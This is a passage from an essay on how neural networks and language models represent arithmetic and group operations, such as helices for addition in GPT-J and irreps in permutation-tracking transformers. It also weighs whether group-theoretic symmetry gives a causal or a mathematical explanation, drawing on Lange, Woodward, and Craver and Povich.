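A peak in the spectrum doesn't guarantee that a model can use the feature. *Convergent Evolution* compares architectures trained on the same text and finds that LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, have more prominent peaks than transformers. Yet a linear classifier can predict a number's remainder from the transformer embeddings, but does no better than chance with the LSTM embeddings. For example, a single cosine with period 10 produces a peak but has the same value at 1 and 9, so it can't distinguish those two remainders.

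Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three pretrained models, without fine-tuning, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5% of the problems, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. The researchers fitted the internal vector for a number $a$ with a linear term in $a$ plus sines and cosines with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, a shape they call a generalised helix. They chose period 100 partly because they expected a base-10 pattern. A Fourier transform of the vectors shows a period-2 component for 360 numbers but not for 361, probably because 361 is not a whole number of periods.

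To test the helix, they gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix's prediction for $a$. They then measured how much the logit of the original answer, $a+b$, rose. The table shows the largest average rise at any layer.

| Replacement vector | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual vector for $a$ | 8.34 | 100% |
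| Helix | 7.21 | 86% |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 | 82% |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 | 37% |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result isn't due only to having enough functions to fit. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses these features to add. The helix is a less complete description for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving $x-a=0$, where it does worse than the principal components.

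The helix also helps explain GPT-J's mistakes. If the model scored each answer by adding the cosines of its error at the four periods, with equal weight, the right answer would score 4, an answer off by 1 would score 1.12, and one off by 10 would score 3.81. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 74% are off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failed carrying could be the cause, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry.

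They also traced how GPT-J computes the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. About 1% of the neurons are enough to solve 80% of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ preserves roughly three quarters of the performance.

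Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, which adds angles. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, likewise describes placing numbers on several circles as a trick that small networks and language models share. They do share this encoding, but the evidence that they also compute the sum in the same way is much weaker. If a model stores every number as a helix, its representation of the answer will be a helix in $a+b$ no matter how it computed the answer. The same problem arose with the permutation networks, because every account of them predicts that $\rho(ab)$ appears in the activations.

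Kantamneni and Tegmark say they couldn't isolate the computation that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for $a+b$, but they suspect that the models use the angle-addition formulas. The helix for $a+b$ also has a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and they think this model probably uses a modified algorithm. Yip and colleagues worked out the combining step in small transformers by comparing the input and output phases of individual neurons. A similar measurement in GPT-J would directly test whether its neurons multiply in the same way.

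### Products of many elements

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extend the small-network theory from two elements to a sequence of $k$. The network has one hidden layer, its activation function is a polynomial of degree $k$, and it must predict the product of the whole sequence. As in the work by Kunin and colleagues, a chosen signal $x$ encodes the group elements and training starts from vanishingly small weights. Marchetti and colleagues show that the network then learns one irrep at a time (together with its complex conjugate), provided that neurons stay with their irrep once they start to grow. The next irrep is always the remaining one with the largest value of

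$$\frac{\|\hat x(\rho)\|^{k+1}}{(C_\rho d_\rho)^{(k-1)/2}}.$$

Here $\|\hat x(\rho)\|$ is the largest singular value of the signal's Fourier coefficient at $\rho$, and $d_\rho$ is the dimension of $\rho$. $C_\rho$ is 1 if $\rho$ is its own complex conjugate and 2 otherwise. For two elements of a cyclic group, this gives the cube rule described earlier.

With one-hot inputs every coefficient has size 1, so for $S_5$ only the dimension matters. These are the resulting values:

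| Length of sequence | Sign | Dimension 4 | Dimension 5 | Dimension 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |

The preference for small irreps is mild for pairs and becomes extreme for long sequences. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that this is why Chughtai and colleagues, who used pairs, saw only a loose tendency to learn smaller irreps first. Marchetti and colleagues call their result a form of strong universality, but it concerns only the order of learning. It also can't explain why networks prefer the standard irrep of $S_5$ to its product with the sign, because the two tie in the predicted order. Strictly, the theorem assumes there are no such ties, so it doesn't cover one-hot inputs.

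A different encoding can reverse the order. A network learns a four-dimensional irrep of $S_5$ before the sign irrep only if the four-dimensional irrep's coefficient is larger than the sign's by at least 26% for pairs and 76% for sequences of ten. In experiments with pairs, networks learned the irreps in the predicted order for both abelian and non-abelian groups.

The formula compares the best possible neuron for each irrep, which determines what grows first. It doesn't count how many neurons end up at each irrep, so the ranking doesn't contradict the finding by He and colleagues that neurons trained on $S_4$ settled more often on higher-dimensional irreps.

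Long sequences are expensive for a single hidden layer. To multiply $k$ numbers, it can use the identity

$$z_1\cdots z_k = \frac{1}{k!\,2^k}\sum_{\varepsilon_i=\pm1}\varepsilon_1\cdots\varepsilon_k\,(\varepsilon_1z_1+\dots+\varepsilon_kz_k)^k,$$

which takes one neuron for each of the $2^k$ choices of signs. For $C_{113}$, the construction needs 336 neurons for pairs and 315,392 for sequences of ten. Marchetti and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in general, and 2,205 training runs on cyclic groups fit the predicted scaling.

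Deeper and recurrent networks avoid this problem because multiplication is associative. A recurrent network can multiply by one element at a time, and a deep network can multiply neighbouring pairs, then pairs of those products, finishing in about $\log_2 k$ layers. Marchetti and colleagues build both networks from copies of the two-element circuit, so each irrep stays separate throughout. They don't prove that training finds these solutions, but recurrent networks trained on pairs of cyclic numbers provide partial evidence. The matrix that carries information from step to step becomes nearly block-diagonal, with separate blocks for different irreps.

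### Transformers that track permutations

Trained transformers also combine neighbouring blocks. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each of the groups $S_3$ and $S_5$. They fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, to give the running product after every step, and repeated the experiment with other sizes and GPT-2 models. Some of the trained models behave as if each layer multiplies neighbouring blocks in pairs, doubling the block length, so a sequence of 100 permutations needs about seven layers. The researchers call this the associative algorithm.

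Other models first compute the parity of the product, then use an associative procedure for the rest. Parity is easy to compute because a model only has to count the odd permutations, in any order. Whether the count is even or odd determines the value of the sign irrep, or equivalently which coset of the even permutations contains the product. This rules out half of the candidates.

The evidence that these models use parity is good. A linear classifier can read the parity of the product from early layers, well before it can read the product itself. When Li and colleagues copied activations between sequences at intermediate layers, the models gave answers with the wrong parity, as the account predicts. Some attention heads also focus on odd permutations. In the $S_5$ models that use parity, the two clearest heads did so at 84% and 81% of the sequence lengths tested, while no head in the associative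 models exceeded 6%.

The parity models learn parity first and the full product later. Marchetti and colleagues derive a similar order, although their theorem doesn't cover transformers. The associative models learn both together, and in some of them a linear classifier can't read parity from any layer. By contrast, all the small $S_5$ networks that Stander and colleagues trained had sign neurons.

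The order of the training data alone can determine which mechanism a model learns. GPT-2 models learn the associative algorithm and the parity mechanism about equally often, while Pythia models usually learn the associative algorithm if pretrained and the parity mechanism if not. Training first on parity alone makes both families more likely to learn the parity mechanism. Models that learn the associative algorithm generally remain accurate on longer sequences.

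For $S_3$, the parity models arrange the six possible products as a triangular prism. One axis is parity, and each of the three clusters around it contains one even and one odd permutation. There are only six ways to pair the even permutations with the odd ones, and each gives the left or right cosets of some two-element subgroup, so finding cosets here is not evidence for a coset circuit. The clusters in one $S_5$ model are more suggestive. They group the products by the position of object 1, with two positions merged to give four clusters. Small networks often track cosets of this kind, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether the model uses these clusters.

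Li and colleagues stress that their measurements give necessary but not sufficient conditions for each algorithm. The measurements show which stretch of the sequence a layer has combined, but not how the layer multiplies two permutations. Irreps, cosets and $\rho$-sets are meant to explain that multiplication step, which seems brittle in the parity models and may rely on memorised cases there. It is also unknown whether language models use either mechanism to follow events described in ordinary language.

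## What group theory explains that the circuit does not

A complete account of one trained network would list its weights, its activations on every input and how they combine into logits, but it would not explain why training with another seed produces different frequencies. The theorem that the task's group has certain irreps helps explain this and a few other things, although it does not involve the network's weights.

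### Two explanations of one network

To compute 5 + 9, the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 looks up the sines and cosines of 5 and 9 at its five key frequencies. It combines them into sines and cosines of the sum, then turns those into logits that peak at 14. The theory of $C_{113}$ isn't enough to work this out, because it allows 56 frequencies and doesn't determine which of them this network uses.

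| Question | Does the circuit explain it? | Does group theory explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| How does this network compute 5 + 9? | Yes | No |
| What happens if we delete frequency 14? | Yes | No |
| Which inputs have small margins? | Yes | No |
| Why can a network with other frequencies do exactly as well? | No | Yes, if a relabelling connects the two |
| Why do the input tables for $S_5$ have rank 17? | In part | In part |
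| Which features could a network for an untried group use? | No | Yes |
| When will a network generalise? | No | No |

Symmetry only partly explains why other frequencies work. Doubling every number modulo 113 turns the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 into 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9, and the relabelled network has exactly the same loss on the complete table. But another seed of the same transformer uses only 40, 44 and 53. No relabelling turns five frequencies into three, so symmetry doesn't explain why both networks are accurate. They are accurate because 113 is prime, which makes every non-zero frequency peak only at the right answer, and because the amplitudes are high enough to make the margins large.

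Group theory explains why the rank that Chughtai and colleagues found is no higher than 17, but only the arrangement of the neurons can explain why it is that high. Tables built from the standard and sign irreps can't have a rank above 17, whatever the circuit, but they can have a lower one. In a single $\rho$-set circuit, all neurons share the vector $a$, so the left table's functions $v^\top\rho(x)a$ span only four dimensions, and adding the sign gives a rank of 5. Four such circuits with independent vectors $a$ would reach a rank of 17, and they would need 100 of the network's 119 standard neurons.

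None of the experiments described so far used the symmetry group of the Fano plane, a figure with seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. The group consists of the 168 permutations of the points that map lines to lines. Its irreps have dimensions 1, 3, 3, 6, 7 and 8, whose squares sum to 168, and any of them except the trivial one can identify the answer alone. If networks learn irreps with small $\rho$-sets more often, as they seem to for $S_5$, the six-dimensional irrep should be the most common, because its smallest $\rho$-set has seven vectors, compared with 42 for the three-dimensional irreps. The list of possible features is proven, but the prediction about which is most common is a guess based only on $S_5$. Chughtai and colleagues hope for a similar "periodic table" of universal features in real tasks.

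Neither explanation predicts when a network generalises. The dihedral and dicyclic groups of order 104 have the same character table, yet networks took about twice as long to learn the dicyclic one. Symmetry implies that generalisation times have the same distribution in runs ending with frequency 14 as in those ending with frequency 35, but it does not determine that distribution.

David Marr's levels of description (1982) fit only part of this comparison. The irreps belong to the problem the network solves, and the circuit belongs to the procedure and its physical form. But the levels describe a finished system, so they do not cover why training from different seeds produces different frequencies.

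### Explanations that don't work by citing causes

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanation in Mathematics*, the dominant accounts of scientific explanation are causal, meaning that they explain a fact by giving its cause or mechanism. Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, argues that some explanations of physical facts work differently. For example, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any because 3 doesn't divide 23. Lange accepts that the numbers of strawberries and children are causes of her failure, but they explain it by making success mathematically impossible, which is a stronger kind of impossibility than any law about forces could provide.

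Under Lange's definition, the explanatory facts must either be more necessary than ordinary causal laws or count, in context, as part of the arrangement the question asks about. The number of children is a fact of the second kind, because the question is about dividing these strawberries among these children.

One fact can have both a causal and a mathematical explanation. A double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the bob of another, has at least four positions in which it can stay at rest. A physicist can find them by calculating the forces. Lange also gives a topological explanation. Two angles fix the double pendulum's position, so its possible positions form a torus. An energy function on a torus has at least one maximum, one minimum and two saddle points, and the pendulum can rest at each of these. This explanation covers every double pendulum, including those with uneven weights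 or attached springs. Calculating the forces for two different double pendulums would show that each has at least four rest positions, but it would make the similarity look like a coincidence.

*There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* (Woodward, 2025) relies on another test, which Woodward set out in 2003. An explanation should show what the outcome depends on, by letting us work out what would have happened if things had been different.

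These papers develop their accounts with examples such as strawberries, pendulums and coins. Applying the accounts to trained networks goes beyond the papers' arguments.

### The argument, premise by premise

The symmetry argument seems a good candidate for a non-causal explanation of why networks trained modulo 113 are as likely to learn frequency 14 as frequency 35.

1. Multiplying every number by 59 preserves addition modulo 113 and turns frequency 14 into frequency 35.
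2. Relabelled starting points have even chances and training applies a uniform rule to all numbers, so the two frequencies are equally likely.
3. The even chances and the uniform rule are part of the arrangement that the question asks about.
4. An explanation that rests only on mathematics and on such parts of the arrangement is non-causal.

It is certain that $14 \times 59 = 826$ leaves remainder 35, but the even chances and the uniform rule are properties of the training program and may not hold. Even in a standard run they hold only approximately, because relabelling changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, and this can change the last digits through rounding. These differences might lead a relabelled run to a different result, but there is no obvious reason why they should favour one frequency.

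Lange's account of mathematical explanation allows contingent facts, provided that the question takes them as given. In his example, a mother fails to divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children, and the explanation is mathematical even though she could have had 24. This is the best reply to the objection that an explanation looks like an ordinary causal one if it depends on the initialisation or optimiser, which an engineer could have chosen differently.

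Whether an explanation is mathematical or causal can depend on what the questioner wants to know. Lange discusses an example from Peter Lipton, in which sticks are thrown spinning into the air. At any moment, more of them are nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, because there are more ways to be nearly horizontal. If the question assumes that the throw favours no direction and asks how the result can still be uneven, Lange counts the explanation as mathematical. If the question asks for the causes of the result, the evenness of the throw is part of the answer, and the explanation is causal. *“Because” without “Cause”* also uses sticks as an example of non-causal explanation, but presents the explanation as a statistical argument with plausible assumptions.

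For networks, the result about frequencies does not follow just from assuming a procedure that treats all numbers alike. Modulo 12, such a procedure need not make frequencies 2 and 3 equally common. The group's automorphisms carry the equal treatment over from numbers to frequencies, and they do so completely only for some groups.

The last premise is the weakest, because training a neural network is itself a calculation. If the question fixes the initial weights, the training split and the optimiser, the final weights follow by arithmetic. By the same standard, a complete record of the training run would be a mathematical explanation of its result, even though such a record is as close to a causal history as anyone could get.

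*The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* (Craver and Povich, 2017) describes the general problem that almost any causal explanation might become mathematical if the question takes the causal facts for granted. In a standard example of causal explanation, the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the flagpole's shadow. But if the question assumes that light travels in straight lines and that the ground is flat, only trigonometry is left to explain the length.

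Lange's point about coincidence distinguishes the two cases better than necessity does. Step-by-step records of two training runs could show that a network and its relabelled counterpart reach the same loss, but not why. The automorphism shows that the two losses must be equal. This equality is also a better candidate for a non-causal explanation than the equal chances are, because it holds for any two networks whose weights are relabelled copies of each other, however they were trained.

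Asking a narrower question can separate the mathematical part of an explanation from the causal part. Biologists have suggested that some cicadas have life cycles of a prime number of years because such cycles coincide less often with those of predators. Lange regards this explanation as causal because it describes natural selection. In his view, only the narrower fact that prime cycles coincide less often has a mathematical explanation. In the margin argument, likewise, it is a theorem that maximum-margin networks have one frequency per neuron, but whether training ends near such a network is a causal question. Andersen, in *Complements, Not Competitors*, argues more generally that specifying more precisely which fact is to be explained reveals causal and non-causal explanations that complement each other.

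Group theory also does well on Woodward's test. If the task had been addition modulo 112, the 56 frequencies would have fallen into nine classes, and only frequencies in the same class would have had to be equally common. If the inputs had been signals with one dominant wave, even frequencies in the same class could have differed in how common they were. These counterfactuals don't make the explanation non-causal, because a researcher can intervene on the modulus and the encoding as on any other cause. But nobody can intervene on the fact that 113 is prime, so the result depends partly on something no experiment can change.

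### Running the explanation backwards

Craver and Povich's further objection concerns the direction of explanation. Suppose the mother did divide her strawberries evenly. Since 3 doesn't divide 23, she didn't have 23. This argument uses the same mathematics as Lange's, but her success is only evidence about how many strawberries she had and doesn't explain the number. Craver and Povich construct such reversals for all of Lange's main examples, including the sticks. If more sticks are vertical than horizontal, the throw was probably biased, but the sticks don't explain the bias.

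The symmetry argument also works in reverse. If thousands of runs modulo 113 produced frequency 14 much more often than 35, a researcher could conclude that the starting points weren't equally likely or that the optimiser treated some numbers differently. That would be a sensible way to find a bug, but the counts wouldn't explain the bug. Since the mathematics is the same in both directions, something other than the mathematics must determine which direction is an explanation.

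*Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* (2020) reports Lange's reply that the empirical fact is part of the arrangement in question in a genuine explanation, but not in a reversal. The initialisation is part of what anyone means by a training procedure, whereas the counts are a result of it. Craver and Povich had considered this kind of reply and doubted that it works, because someone asking a question can take almost anything for granted. For example, one can ask why the starting points were biased in the runs that favoured frequency 14.

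Craver and Povich locate the direction of explanation in ordinary facts about the world, such as which events produce which. This is easy to accept for a trained network, since the initial weights come before the final ones and produce them. They conclude that mathematical necessity and natural facts are two aspects of one explanation. That seems the better reading of the equal chances, because training produces the frequencies and the automorphisms limit what this kind of training can produce. A purely non-causal reading can't rule out the reversal without an account of which facts belong to a question.

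### Redescription and competing circuits

A more basic worry is that irreps only redescribe the circuit. Any set of weights can be decomposed into irreps, so the decomposition alone explains nothing, and for modular addition it gives the same sines and cosines already used to describe the circuit. Lange illustrates this kind of failed explanation with planetary orbits, which are roughly ellipses. Every point on an ellipse has the same total distance from two fixed points, but this doesn't explain why the orbits are elliptical, because it only restates their shape.

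Some uses of group theory only restate what the circuit already shows. For example, it is true that a network's logits are sums of characters of $C_{113}$, but this doesn't explain why they are sums of cosines, because it is the same fact in other words. The symmetry argument uses no measurement of any network's weights. Its conclusion could have been reached before anyone trained a network, and counts from new runs could show that one of its assumptions is false. Group theory therefore adds to the explanation when we compare seeds, but not when we only translate one circuit into irreps.

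Irreps also don't determine the mechanism. Where Chughtai and colleagues had inferred matrix multiplication, Stander and colleagues inferred cosets. They conclude that more than one theory can fit observational data, and that a proposed mechanism should be treated as a theory until experiments have tested it thoroughly.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), a preprint of their study, Wu and colleagues give a geometric picture that shows what the irreps leave open. Treat each matrix $\rho(t)$ as a list of numbers, and let $t = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which is the identity for the right answer $z$. The contribution of a $\rho$-set circuit to the logit is then a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(t)$,

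$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\langle \rho(t), Z\rangle,$$

where the matrix $Z$ depends only on the vector $a$ and the $\rho$-set. The circuit works if this weighted sum separates the identity matrix from all the others. For a faithful irrep, suitable weights always exist, because using the identity matrix as the weights gives the character, as in GCR. Other weights also separate the right answer, and the neurons determine which ones a network uses. Wu and colleagues don't prove that the circuit's form can always supply suitable weights.

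Two circuits can differ even when they use the same irrep and the same number of neurons. The symmetry group of the Fano plane has a six-dimensional irrep with two $\rho$-sets of seven vectors, one corresponding to the points and one to the lines. A circuit built on the first set tests where a symmetry sends points, and a circuit built on the second tests where it sends lines. The circuits use cosets of non-conjugate subgroups, and each needs 49 neurons. So the irrep alone doesn't determine which circuit a network has. But an automorphism of the group exchanges points and lines, so both circuits should be equally common across seeds.

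Lange's pendulum example suggests the best defence of group theory here. The topological explanation covers pendulums with different forces because it doesn't determine where any particular pendulum comes to rest. In the same way, the irreps can explain what networks with different circuits have in common. But anyone who accepts this defence must give up the claim that the irreps explain how a network multiplies, which is what Chughtai and colleagues originally proposed GCR to explain.

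### One run and many runs

Suppose that every network trained modulo 113 learned exactly five frequencies. By symmetry, all 56 possible frequencies are equally likely to be learned, and their probabilities must add up to five, so each has a probability of 5/56, or 8.9%. This calculation uses no information about what happens during training, so it is an open question what the number explains.

The symmetry argument doesn't explain why a particular run learned frequency 14, because it would apply just as well if the run had learned 35. Woodward rejects explanations of this kind. In his view, a coin's make-up can explain why it has a certain probability of landing heads, but that probability, even if high, doesn't explain why a particular toss landed heads. On this view, the symmetry argument explains only why the frequencies are equally likely to be learned.

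It is harder to say whether probabilities explain the observed counts. In 100 runs, frequency 14 should appear about nine times, give or take three. In 10,000 runs it should appear about 893 times, give or take 28, so the relative variation falls from about 32% to 3%. Woodward holds that probabilities don't explain such counts either. A very uneven count remains possible even in 10,000 runs, so the theory gives only a probability for the count, and he sees no difference in principle between explaining a count this way and explaining a single toss.

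Lange's *In Defense of Really Statistical Explanations* (2022) takes the opposite view of some collective facts. Lange argues that some explanations are purely statistical and don't describe causes, and that only collective facts can have them. One of his examples, as Craver and Povich describe it, is that the number of alpha particles from a steady source is nearly constant over long periods but fluctuates over short ones. The steadier counts in 10,000 runs closely resemble this example. Lange is replying to Roski, who argues that such explanations are either causal after all or not explanations.

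Unlike the decay of a radioactive atom, the result of a training run is essentially fixed once someone has chosen the seed and the program, and the probability of 8.9% arises only from leaving the seed out. *Drift and Statistically Abstractive Explanation* defends explanations in biology that deliberately leave out relevant factors, and attributes the resulting uncertainty to the omission rather than to real indeterminacy. On this view, the symmetry argument can legitimately explain the population of runs even though it omits the definite cause of each run.

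Nothing in the addition table favours frequency 14 over 35, so the initial weights, the training split or some other accident of that run must have determined which one the network learned. Ding and colleagues traced part of the cause to the initial embedding.
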